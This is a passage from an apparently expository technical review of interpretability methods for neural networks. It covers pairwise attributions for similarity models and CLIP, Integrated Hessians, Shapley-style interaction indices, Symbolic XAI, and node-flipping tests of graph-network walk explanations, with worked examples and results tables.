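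They repeated the test with known answers, this time training BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. The correct explanation links only identical nouns.

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the truth |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| products of the tokens' final embeddings | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Hessian × Product did worse than multiplying the embeddings of the individual tokens, a method that ignores how the network computed them. BiLRP's score may understate its accuracy, because a correct explanation of a wrong count would not match the ground truth. The model's counts on new sentences had a mean squared error of 0.87, so they were often off by about one noun.

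Vasileiou and Eberle used the method to find out why some models judge similarity badly. Models not trained on similarity often matched identical words, and much of the relevance went to the markers that separate sentences. When one sentence was in English and the other in German, a multilingual model's agreement with human ratings dropped sharply, and pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs received less relevance than when both sentences were in English.

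They say that on biomedical texts SGPT, a model based on a GPT-style network, matched specialised vocabulary, while BERT relied on pairs such as "cancer" and "cancer". The evidence for SGPT is mixed, because its strongest pairs include "miR-223" with "regulates" but also "regulated" with "of".

With 768 numbers in the embedding, explaining one pair of sentences takes 1,536 passes, or about two minutes on the graphics processor they used.

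### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) deals with gates and biases in another way. (A Siamese model uses the same encoder for both inputs.) It averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral reference input, such as a sequence of blank tokens, to the actual input, instead of taking the gradient only at the actual input. The result is an integrated Jacobian, a table of the average effect of each input feature on each number in the embedding. Multiplying the tables for the two inputs together, and then by the features' differences from their references, gives one score per pair of features.

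A one-number encoder that outputs max(0, input − 1) shows the advantage of integrating the gradients. Inputs of 3 and 2 have embeddings of 2 and 1, so their similarity is 2 × 1 = 2. Both gradients are 1, so Hessian × Product gives the pair a score of 3 × 2 = 6, which is three times the similarity. This happens because the bias breaks positive homogeneity. From 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 after that, so it averages 2/3. From 0 to 2, it averages 1/2. The integrated score is therefore (3 × 2/3) × (2 × 1/2) = 2, which equals the similarity.

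In general, the scores for inputs a and b with references r and s sum to

f(a, b) − f(a, s) − f(r, b) + f(r, s)

This equals the similarity f(a, b) only if every comparison with a reference gives zero. Möller and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every other embedding and dropping the usual rescaling of embeddings to equal length. The model then needs further training, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 (out of 100) in the best case.

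The averaging also needs more steps for early layers. For layer 9 of that model, 50 steps along the line brought the sum of the scores to within about 0.005 of the similarity, but for the earliest layers 2,500 steps were not enough. Researchers therefore often attribute to a middle or late layer. Each token's numbers there already contain information from its neighbours, so a score for the token "good" at layer 9 may partly reflect a "not" before it.

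Möller and colleagues also measured how many pairs are needed to account for a prediction. The top 5% of pairs by absolute score summed to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the deviation below 5 points, they had to include 78% of all pairs. Showing only the few strongest pairs can therefore mislead readers about why two sentences got their score.

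### Images and captions

CLIP, a widely used model, compares images with captions using a separate encoder for each. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller (the same Möller), Tilli and colleagues (2024) applied integrated Jacobians to CLIP. They skipped the retraining and accepted scores that only approximately sum to the similarity.

In Moeller and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's original CLIP on the COCO dataset, the image patch that scored highest for a word naming an object lay inside that object's bounding box in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for the best competing method they tested. When an image contained two objects named in the caption, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. They conclude that matches raise CLIP's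 similarity score and mismatches lower it. When they replaced an object in 100 captions with a plausible wrong one, the score for the image region fell in 95.2% of them. CLIP does poorly on objects that usually appear together, as in bathrooms or on sports fields, and such scenes caused about half of the failures they examined.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, object that pairs across the two inputs miss interactions within one input. Two words of the same caption can interact because the encoder is nonlinear. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of words and image patches, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula with a term for every token and every pair of tokens, including pairs within one input. It uses up to two million similarity values. Since the encoders work separately,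 that many values could come from pairing about 1,450 masked images with as many masked captions.

They compared the methods on pictures assembled from several photographs. The measure is the share of total score that has the right sign, positive between a word and its own object and negative elsewhere:

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (a first-order heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
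| integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The heatmap's score fell almost to the random score of 0.25 with four objects, which is strong evidence that single-feature scores can't explain these models. Integrated Jacobians scored best with several objects, but did much worse than FIxLIP at predicting which words and patches could be removed without lowering the similarity. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the method's lack of terms for single tokens and for pairs within one input. The two results are compatible because the first measure considers only pairs across the inputs, while removing a word also changes how the rest of the caption is encoded.

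*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a version of CLIP for biomedical images and text. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares pair relevances with human eye movements. In a well-known experiment from 1999, people looked at a cake before it was mentioned when they heard "the boy will eat", but not when they heard "the boy will move". Four CLIP models showed the same pattern across the 18 original images. The verb that singled out one object raised that object's lead over the others by 0.27, on a scale where all positive scores sum to 1. Once the sentence named the object, the difference almost disappeared.

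The agreement is striking for models not trained to predict the next word, though Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect only a learned association between "eat" and "cake". They excluded a fifth model because it gave the target object negative scores, and they set all negative scores for the other four to zero because they considered them unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier reading of negative scores as penalties for mismatches. If negative scores are unreliable, the 65.6% figure is weaker evidence about CLIP than it seems.

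### The route behind a pair score

The relevance of a pair of input features doesn't show how the network combined them. In the linear example, the pairs (x₁, x′₁) and (x₂, x′₁) both score 6, but the first pair gets 3 through each of the two embedding numbers, while the second gets all 6 through the second number. Deleting the first embedding number would halve the score of (x₁, x′₁) and leave the score of (x₂, x′₁) unchanged, but the final table doesn't show this difference.

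The sum has far more terms for deep encoders. In the digit-matching network, 10,000 paths lead from an input feature to each of the 50 embedding numbers, so a pair relevance sums over 50 × 10,000 × 10,000, or five billion, combinations of a path in one copy of the encoder with a path in the other. Integrated Jacobians mix the paths further, because they average over inputs for which different ReLUs are on. FIxLIP doesn't involve paths, because it uses only the model's outputs.

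Each Rₘ(i) in BiLRP comes from an ordinary LRP pass and is a sum of path scores, so one could recover the paths by applying the masks that isolate a walk in GNN-LRP to both copies of the encoder. Even just keeping the embedding numbers separate would help where they have a clear meaning, as in the bigram network. For example, if two tables both contain 234, the relevance that links their 3s combines a match through the bigram 23 with another through 34.

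## Paths and feature interactions are different things

The term "higher-order" covers two kinds of explanation. A path score is the share of the output attributed to a particular route through the network. An interaction is what remains of the joint effect of several inputs after subtracting their separate effects. Sharing a route is neither necessary nor sufficient for inputs to interact.

Suppose a hidden unit adds two inputs, a and b, and the network outputs the sum. Both inputs reach the output through the same unit. But a adds the same amount whatever the value of b, so the two don't interact.

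The opposite case occurs in a one-layer graph network on the chain A–B–C. Each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, and the read-out sums the results. If A and C start at 1 and B starts at 0, node B gets 1 and the others get 0, so the output is 1. If either A or C starts at 0 instead, the output is 0. The output therefore depends entirely on the combination of A and C. But a walk in a one-layer network visits at most two nodes, and A and C aren't neighbours, so no walk visits both.

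Path scores also depend on how the network computes its output, whereas interactions depend only on the function it computes. A second network could compute a + b with a separate hidden unit for each input. Its paths would be different, but the inputs still wouldn't interact. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) argues that measures of interaction should have this independence, known as implementation invariance, because scores might otherwise reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. Someone looking for a circuit, however, is studying those details.

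### Subtracting the separate effects

The usual definition comes from game theory, with features as the players and the model's output as their joint payoff. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present and all others have a neutral value, the baseline. The interaction of features i and j is then

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set. This is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. The answer can change with the other features present, so Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the difference for any set T of other features:

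Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Inclusion–exclusion extends the idea to sets of any size. The term for a set L is

μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · v(S), summed over all subsets S of L

where |L| is the number of features in L. Each term, known as a Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi term, is what remains of v(L) after subtracting the terms of all smaller sets. Together they add up to the model's output.

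The two senses of "higher-order" agree in the two-node linear graph. Removing nodes gives a joint term of 13.5 − 2 − 4 = 7.5, which is also the total score of the walks that visit both nodes.

They agree only because the features are whole nodes. If we set A's starting value to zero but leave A in the graph, the output is 9. Doing the same to B gives 4.5. These add up to the full output of 13.5, so the two starting values don't interact, even though walks still run between the nodes. This is because the network is linear in its starting values. Deleting nodes produces an interaction because it also deletes their edges, and the output contains products of edges.

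Even a second-order Taylor term is not always an interaction. For example, the bag that contains the edge between A and B twice has a score of 1.5. Inclusion–exclusion over the three connections gives the same 1.5, but as the effect of that edge alone, because no other connection is involved.

### Why second derivatives vanish

For smooth functions, the natural measure of interaction is the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the slope in one input changes with another. In a ReLU network, this derivative is zero almost everywhere, because the network is a linear function of its input until some ReLU switches on or off. At the switching points, the second derivative doesn't exist. As Janizek and colleagues point out, a method that measures interactions by the second derivatives at the input can't find any in such a network.

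GNN-LRP and BiLRP avoid this problem in different ways. GNN-LRP, by Schnake and colleagues, expands the output in terms of the graph's edges. The same edges recur in every layer, so the expansion has higher-order terms even when every gate is fixed. BiLRP is second-order because a similarity model ends by multiplying two embeddings. Within a linear region, each embedding is linear in its own input, so the product has nonzero second derivatives only for pairs with one feature from each input.

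Neither method covers the interactions that ReLUs create, where one feature determines whether another one's signal gets through.

### Two neurons

The neuron ReLU(a − b) shows the difference. With a = 3 and b = 2, it outputs 1. LRP-0 gives a score of 3 to a and −2 to b, with no joint term. Setting an input to zero removes it, and the output is then 3 with a alone and 0 with b alone, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. The joint term is therefore 1 − 3 − 0 = −2. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but removal assigns the −2 to the pair, since b can lower the output only if a has raised it.

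The second neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. It works as a logical AND because either input alone gives 0. Removal assigns the whole output to the pair, but gradient × input gives each input a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1, as if each input contributed by itself.

| | a | b | joint | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − b), gradients or LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | none | none |
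| ReLU(a − b), removal | 3 | 0 | −2 | none |
| ReLU(a + b − 1), gradients | 1 | 1 | none | −1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1), removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Changing γ doesn't help. With γ = 1, LRP gives the inputs of the first neuron scores of 1.5 and −0.5, but still has no joint term. If LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, the inputs of the second neuron get 0.5 each, the same scores they would get in a neuron that averages them.

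### Integrated Hessians

One way to recover interactions from derivatives is to look beyond the input itself. Integrated gradients, the first-order counterpart of integrated Jacobians, multiplies the average gradient on the line from a baseline x′ to the input x by the difference between the two. The score it gives feature i is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients again, this time to the score. The result, which they call Integrated Hessians, is

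Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

for two different features. The score Γᵢᵢ, which represents the feature's own effect, has an extra term with the first derivative. All the scores together sum to f(x) − f(x′), with each pair counted in both orders.

The integral still needs second derivatives, so the method replaces each ReLU in the trained network with the smooth function SoftPlus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx)). A larger β brings SoftPlus closer to the ReLU, but the sharper bend requires more sample points along the line. For a network with one layer, the number of points needed has a proven upper bound that grows with β². In practice, fewer than 300 points were generally enough for the scores to sum approximately to the right total.

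Integrated Hessians can detect interactions that first-order scores miss. The paper that introduced the method gives the example of a network that computes exclusive or, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output and the integrated gradients scores are the same whether both inputs are on or both are off. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative score when both are on, because each input cancels the other's effect.

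But its scores differ from those from removal. For the AND neuron, as β grows, the pair's score approaches 0.35 (both orders together) and each input's own score approaches 0.33. Removal gives the pair 1 and each input 0. The plain product ab with both inputs at 1 has a similar problem, so the ReLU isn't the cause. The first application gives half the product to each input, and the second divides each half equally between the two inputs. Half the output is therefore counted as separate effects, although neither input has any effect when the other is zero.

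For ReLU(a − b), the pair's score depends on the smoothing. It is about −0.7 with β = 10 and about −0.16 with β = 100, and it approaches zero as β grows further, because the ReLU doesn't switch anywhere between (0, 0) and (3, 2). Scaling the input of a ReLU network without biases doesn't switch any gates, so with a baseline of zero and a sharp enough β, Integrated Hessians normally agrees with gradient × input and gives no interactions. For the same reason, the second derivatives of Eberle and colleagues' similarity models stay the same along the line from the baseline to the input. Hessian × Product and Integrated Hessians therefore give scores for pairs across the inputs that differ only by a constant factor, which is why Eberle and colleagues can describe the first method as a reduction of the second.

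Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on networks trained on sums of pairwise functions, such as products and maxima, where they knew the interactions in advance. They removed the top-ranked interactions from the data, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than every other method they tested except an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which took far more computation.

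They also compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that it was negative, with mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This suggests that only the transformer had learned the negation. In another sentence, several negative adjectives interacted positively because each additional adjective makes less difference once the sentence is already negative.

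### Shapley interactions

Game theorists usually average over contexts instead of points on a line. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when the feature joins, over all orders in which the features could join. The Shapley interaction index does the same for the difference Δᵢⱼ. With d features, it is

Σ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! · Δᵢⱼ(T), summed over all sets T without i and j

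*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the Shapley interaction index as the Shapley value of feature i when feature j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. The Banzhaf interaction index uses the same differences but gives every set T of other features equal weight. FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues' method for CLIP, uses a weighted Banzhaf interaction index.

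The scores from the Shapley interaction index don't necessarily sum to the output. The Shapley values of single features already do, so adding scores for pairs can change the total. For example, with a = 3, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, ReLU(a − b) outputs 1. The Shapley values are 2 and −1 and the interaction is −2, so the scores sum to −1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues restore conservation in their Shapley–Taylor index by changing the single-feature scores. If the explanation includes pairs but no larger sets, a single feature gets only its effect when added to the empty set. A pair gets the average of Δᵢⱼ over random orders, where T is the set of features that come before both i and j. The pair scores also include interactions among three or more features.

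Tsai and colleagues object that this gives too much to the largest sets in the explanation. Their index, Faith-Shap, chooses the scores by weighted regression, so that for every subset of features, the scores of the features and pairs inside it add up as closely as possible to v(S). A function that outputs 1 only when three features are all present shows how the indices differ when the explanation stops at pairs:

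| Index | each feature | each pair | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Harsanyi terms are simpler, with 1 for the set of three features and 0 for every other set. None of the three indices can represent this interaction with pairs alone. Faith-Shap gives negative scores to features that never lower the output, which offsets pair scores that are too high. Many indices exist because, as Tsai and colleagues explain, the standard conditions (linearity, symmetry, no credit for features without influence, and conservation) determine unique scores for single features but not for interactions. Each index needs a further condition, and the choice of condition is partly a matter of taste.

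Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because d features have 2ᵈ subsets. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even an approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate interactions only among features with high first-order scores, which can miss features that matter only in combination.

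Recent work tries to reduce this computation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proposes an approximation for both families. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers a case where exact calculation is more practical. If the read-out is a plain sum, two nodes can interact only if information from both reaches a common node. When the graph is large and the network has few layers, most sets of nodes therefore have a Harsanyi term of zero.

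### Symbolic XAI

Symbolic XAI, which Schnake and colleagues proposed in 2024, can work with either walks or removal (XAI stands for explainable AI). It begins by writing the output as a sum of terms μ(L), one for every set of features L. There are two ways to fill in the terms:

- With walks, μ(L) is the total score of all walks that visit every feature in L and no others.
- With removal, μ(L) is the Harsanyi term of L, on the assumption that the output is zero when all features are absent.

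They prove that replacing v(S) in the inclusion–exclusion formula with the subgraph relevance of S gives exactly the walk terms. So walk terms are interactions too, but in a linear version of the network whose gates are fixed at their values for the full input. They match the real network's interactions only if the subgraph relevance of each set predicts what the network would output for that set alone.

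For ReLU(a − b), it doesn't, because b has a relevance of −2 but on its own gives an output of 0. In the one-layer chain A–B–C, walks give 0.5 each to {A, B} and {B, C} if the denominators leave out the bias. Removing whole nodes gives 1 to {A, B, C} and nothing to any smaller set. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in isn't strictly valid for nonlinear networks but consider it quite accurate statistically.

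The next step makes the terms easier to read. A user asks about a logical formula, called a query, and its score is the sum of μ(L) over all sets L for which the formula is true. Three rules determine this:

- A set of features by itself is true for L if L contains at least one of them, so it acts as an OR.
- NOT followed by a set is true if L contains none of its features.
- Two queries joined by AND are true if both are true.

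In the two-node graph, where the terms are 2 for A, 4 for B and 7.5 for both, the scores are:

| Query | True for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | {A, B} | 7.5 |
| A AND NOT B | {A} | 2 |
| NOT A | {B} | 4 |
| A | {A}, {A, B} | 9.5 |
| A OR B | all three sets | 13.5 |

The scores of A and B are their generalised subgraph relevances with α = 1, so their sum counts the joint term twice. Users who want conservation can divide each term by the number of listed queries that are true for its set. A and B then get 5.75 and 7.75, their Shapley values.

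If users don't know what to ask, the method can search for the query whose pattern of true and false values correlates best with the terms. The number of possible queries is huge, so Schnake and colleagues limited queries for sentences to groups of consecutive words and at most two ANDs.

#### Sentences

For the sentence "That was not bad", BERT's positive prediction depended on "not AND bad", while each word without the other scored low. Ordinary LRP gave both words high scores, but those scores don't show that the words work only together.

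A larger test compared phrase scores with human ratings. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators rated each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, and their ratings matched the query that excludes context better than the query that includes it. In a set of film reviews whose annotators had read the whole text, the query with context matched better. This is good evidence that the two queries measure different things, although agreement with human ratings doesn't establish how BERT reached its predictions.

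Schnake and colleagues also removed words one at a time, in an order chosen to keep the output for the target class as low or as high as possible. These are the areas under the resulting curves for 170 SST sentences and 97 reviews:

| | SST, low | SST, high | Reviews, low | Reviews, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic XAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
| PredDiff (removing single words) | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
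| random order | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Symbolic XAI was best in every column, but the comparison favours it. It chose each word based on those already removed, whereas PredDiff ranked all words once at the start. Rerunning PredDiff after every removal would give a stronger baseline.

In 36 sentences such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so," the best query found by the search usually required words after "but" (83.9%) and excluded words before it (93.5%). Schnake and colleagues conclude that BERT ignores the part before "but." When they gave BERT only the part after "but" in 410 sentences, its accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a difference of one sentence.

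This shows that the second part is enough, but not that BERT doesn't use the first. The test used only sentences in which the second part has the same sentiment as the whole, so any good classifier should do well on it alone. A better test would replace the first part with a neutral or positive phrase and measure the change in output.

#### Faces and molecules

In a vision transformer that recognises facial expressions, the mouth without the eyes mattered more for a happy face, and the eyes without the mouth mattered more for a sad one. The query "eyes AND mouth" had little influence for either face, so the network seems to have used the eyes and mouth mostly as separate evidence.

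In the chemical example, a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. The relevance of each oxygen–hydrogen pair, calculated from a SchNet model, correlated strongly with the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the energy of two atoms at a given distance. The scores of single oxygen atoms did not correlate strongly with it. The example covers only one reaction, and the formula depends only on distance, which SchNet receives as input. The result shows that the pair score follows the distance between the atoms, but a first-order score for the distance itself might have done so too.

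### Removal or fixed gates

The main weakness of removal is that its result depends on the baseline, the value that stands in for an absent feature. For ReLU(a − b) with a = 3 and b = 2, a baseline of zero for both inputs gives a joint term of −2. If the baseline for a is 2 instead, the output is 1 with both features present, 3 with only a, 0 with only b and 2 with neither. The joint term is then 1 − 3 − 0 + 2 = 0, so the same two inputs no longer interact.

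A feature often has no obvious neutral value. Dhamdhere and colleagues list several substitutes, including a vector of zeros, an unknown word and the feature's average in the training data. Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training data. The result then depends less on any single baseline, but it is harder to say what a feature's absence means.

Removal also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. As Schnake and colleagues note, a black or white patch over a face adds sharp edges that a shadow or a scarf wouldn't. The problem is worse in chemistry. Physicists define the interaction energy of two atoms as the energy of the pair minus the energies of the separate atoms, which is a Harsanyi term. But if a network was trained only on whole molecules, its prediction for two isolated atoms may be meaningless.

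Propagation avoids these problems because it uses only the activations for the actual input. It also takes much less compute, since one backward pass gives the relevance of a subgraph. But it holds the gates fixed, which assumes that the network would respond to a smaller input in the same way as to the full one. As a result, it doesn't show that both inputs to the AND neuron are necessary, and in a transformer it leaves out any influence that one word has on the attention given to another.

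A high score for walks that visit two atoms or words shows that a signal passed between them, but the network may not need both. The pair and triplet contributions in the molecular studies are interactions in the stand-in. They describe the network's predicted energy only to the extent that the gates would stay the same without the other atoms.

On images of faces, Schnake and colleagues compared the score of "NOT mouth" with the network's output after filling in the mouth area from its surroundings. The two were correlated, and the same held for the eyes, so holding the gates fixed was a usable approximation there. Checking the approximation for any single pair of features takes only four runs of the network: with both features, with each one alone, and with neither.

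## How walk scores are tested for faithfulness

Walk scores are calculated with the network's gates held fixed, so they can incorrectly predict how the output changes when part of the graph is removed. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts these changes. Researchers have tested walk scores in two ways. In the first, they add or remove nodes in the order an explanation gives and record the network's output. In the second, they train a network on artificial data with a known answer and check whether the highest-scoring walks match it.

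### Adding and removing nodes

The first kind of test comes from image classification, where researchers remove pixels in order of relevance and watch the output. Schnake and colleagues remove graph nodes instead and call the test node flipping. After a few steps many nodes are missing at once, so the test needs a score for every group of nodes. Explanations supply this in different ways:

- With node scores, the group's score is the sum over its nodes.
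- With edge scores, it is the sum over the edges inside the group.
- With walk scores, it is the subgraph relevance, the sum over all walks that never leave the group.

The chain A–B–C, where only A starts with a nonzero value, shows why this matters. Each of its five walks scores 1. Four of them visit B, and one of these, ABC, is the only walk that visits C. Removing B should therefore lower the output by 4, and removing C should lower it by 1. Removing both should also lower it by only 4, and the network does output 1 when only A is left. Scores for single nodes can't represent this overlap. Scores of 4 for B and 1 for C would be correct for each removal by itself, but adding them gives a drop of 5 for the pair.

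Node flipping has two versions. In the activation task, the graph starts empty, and each step adds the node that gives the enlarged group the highest score. A good explanation raises the output quickly. In the pruning task, the graph starts complete, and each step removes the node expected to change the output least. A good explanation keeps the output close to its original value as long as possible. The result of either task is the area under the flipping curve, which is the average over all steps of the output in activation, or of its distance from the original output in pruning.

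In the chain, A is the first node added under walk scores, because A alone scores 1 and the others score 0. B is second, because A and B together score 4, while A and C score only 1. The output rises from 1 to 4 to 5, an average of 3.33. The node scores are 5 for A and 0 for B and C, so A is again first, but B and C tie. If C is second, the outputs are 1, 1 and 5, and the average falls to 2.33.

### The results from 2020

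Schnake and colleagues ran both tasks on seven networks. Three classify synthetic graphs by how they grew. In one class, new nodes tend to attach to well-connected nodes, and in the other, to nodes with few links. The remaining four networks are the sentiment classifier, two SchNet models and VGG-16, which they treated as a graph of 14 × 14 image positions.

They compared GNN-LRP with node scores from ordinary LRP, with GNN-GI (the same walks with γ = 0) and with GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the network's output for the weighted graph is as high as possible. These are the activation results, where higher is better (the energy scores are divided by 1,000):

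| Network | Node scores (LRP) | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, convolutional | 2.29 | 2.65 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, isomorphism | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | 19.58 | 20.23 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| SchNet, energy | 10.39 | 10.41 | 10.47 | 10.47 | 8.00 |
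| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 | – | 12.03 | 14.04 | 7.90 |

In the pruning task, lower is better:

| Network | Node scores (LRP) | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, convolutional | 2.55 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 3.39 |
| Synthetic, isomorphism | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 3.77 |
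| Sentiment | 21.16 | 20.37 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy | 5.44 | 5.43 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 6.67 | – | 7.78 | 6.05 | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP scores best in 13 of the 14 comparisons, sometimes tied with GNN-GI. The exception is the activation task on the sentiment network, where GNNExplainer scores 20.23 against GNN-LRP's 20.05. This isn't very surprising, since GNNExplainer searches for edges that make the output high, and the activation task rewards the same thing. Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method" in their benchmark despite this exception.

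The comparison with node scores is the most informative, because LRP's node scores are the walk scores summed by starting node. Both columns therefore contain the same relevance, and the difference between them is the gain from keeping the walks separate. The gain is consistent but often small. In the activation task, node scores achieve between 60% (the spectral network) and 97% (SchNet's energy) of GNN-LRP's improvement over a random order. For VGG-16 the figure is 86%. The scores come without margins of error, so it's hard to tell whether a difference like 10.47 against 10.39 is meaningful.

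### How much of this is γ?

On VGG-16, node scores with a positive γ do better than walk scores with γ = 0, with 13.18 against 12.03 in activation and 6.67 against 7.78 in pruning, where lower is better. They also do better on the synthetic isomorphism network. So for some networks, the choice of propagation rule matters more than whether the explanation consists of nodes or walks.

This is a problem for anyone applying the results to a new network, because the user picks γ. Schnake and colleagues used γ values from 0.5 downwards to explain VGG-16 and 3 to explain the sentiment network. A fair procedure would be to choose γ by node flipping on one set of graphs and report the score on another.

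The two SchNet models need γ = 0, which makes GNN-GI and GNN-LRP identical, so any advantage over node scores must come from the walks. The advantage is tiny for the energy but clear for the dipole moment, where walks score 1.09 against 0.87 for node scores in activation, and 0.26 against 0.40 in pruning, where lower is better. The dipole result is probably the benchmark's cleanest evidence that walks contain useful information that node scores lose. Schnake and colleagues suggest that the dipole moment may involve longer interactions.

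### Graphs the network has never seen

Like all removal methods, node flipping has the weakness of creating inputs unlike the training data. MUTAG molecules average about 18 atoms, so a typical molecule is missing nine or more in the second half of a pruning curve. The problem is worse in the activation task, which starts with one or two atoms. A method that describes the whole molecule correctly could therefore score worse.

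One reply is that every method is tested on the same fragments. This makes the ranking more believable, but only as a measure of how well the methods predict outputs for damaged graphs. A better reply would be to report the first few pruning steps separately, since those graphs are still close to real ones. If GNN-LRP's lead came mostly from the later steps, it would be much weaker evidence of faithfulness.

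### Greedy search and the discount α

The procedure also puts walk scores at a disadvantage, because it adds one node at a time and can overlook nodes that matter only together. Suppose two atoms contribute nothing alone but 10 as a pair, and a third atom contributes 1 by itself. The search adds the third atom first, and the outputs are 1, 1 and 11, an average of 4.33. Starting with the pair would give 0, 10 and 11, an average of 7. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the performance of GNN-GI and GNN-LRP. To reduce the effect, they replace the greedy step at regular intervals with one that chooses a node by its own total score.

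The generalised subgraph relevance of Xiong and colleagues may help with the same problem, because it also counts walks that leave the group, but discounts them by α. In a two-layer network with α = 0.5, each atom of the pair would get between 2.5 and 5 for the walks it shares with its partner. That is more than the third atom's 1, so the search would start with the pair.

Xiong and colleagues tested several values of α on three datasets. In BA-2motif, each graph has a random part and a planted five-node shape, either a house or a ring. They checked whether the first five nodes in the activation order were the planted ones, and α near zero gave the best results. Their explanation is that the rest of the graph is random, so walks that leave the shape add no information.

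The evaluation used activation and pruning on MUTAG and Graph-SST2, a collection of sentences, because neither dataset has a planted answer. The two classes of each dataset were plotted separately, giving eight comparisons across the two tasks. The best α was not always zero, even in the activation task, where one might expect only the group itself to matter. With the best α for each method, LRP beat GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM (a heatmap based on a late layer) and a gradient heatmap in six of the eight comparisons.

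That result is slightly optimistic because it depends on choosing α after seeing the scores. Xiong and colleagues leave to later work the question of how to choose α in advance. It is also unclear why a positive α helps. In a linear network, α = 0 predicts a group's output exactly, so the benefit must come either from looking ahead, as in the example, or from errors in the walk scores that the extra walks happen to offset.

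### Infection chains

Node flipping measures which explanation better predicts the output, but not which one is right. To test explanations against a known answer, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* simulates an epidemic. Each scenario is a random network of 1,000 people, 2% of whom are infected at the start. In each of four steps, every infected person infects each neighbour with a probability of 0.6, and nobody recovers. The simulation records the chain of infections that reached each person.

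A four-layer graph convolutional network was then trained on 80 scenarios to predict who would be infected at the end. Its accuracy on 20 new scenarios was 82.51%. The best possible accuracy is about 83.1%, estimated with an "oracle" that uses all the rules of the simulation and reruns it 1,000 times from the same starting point.

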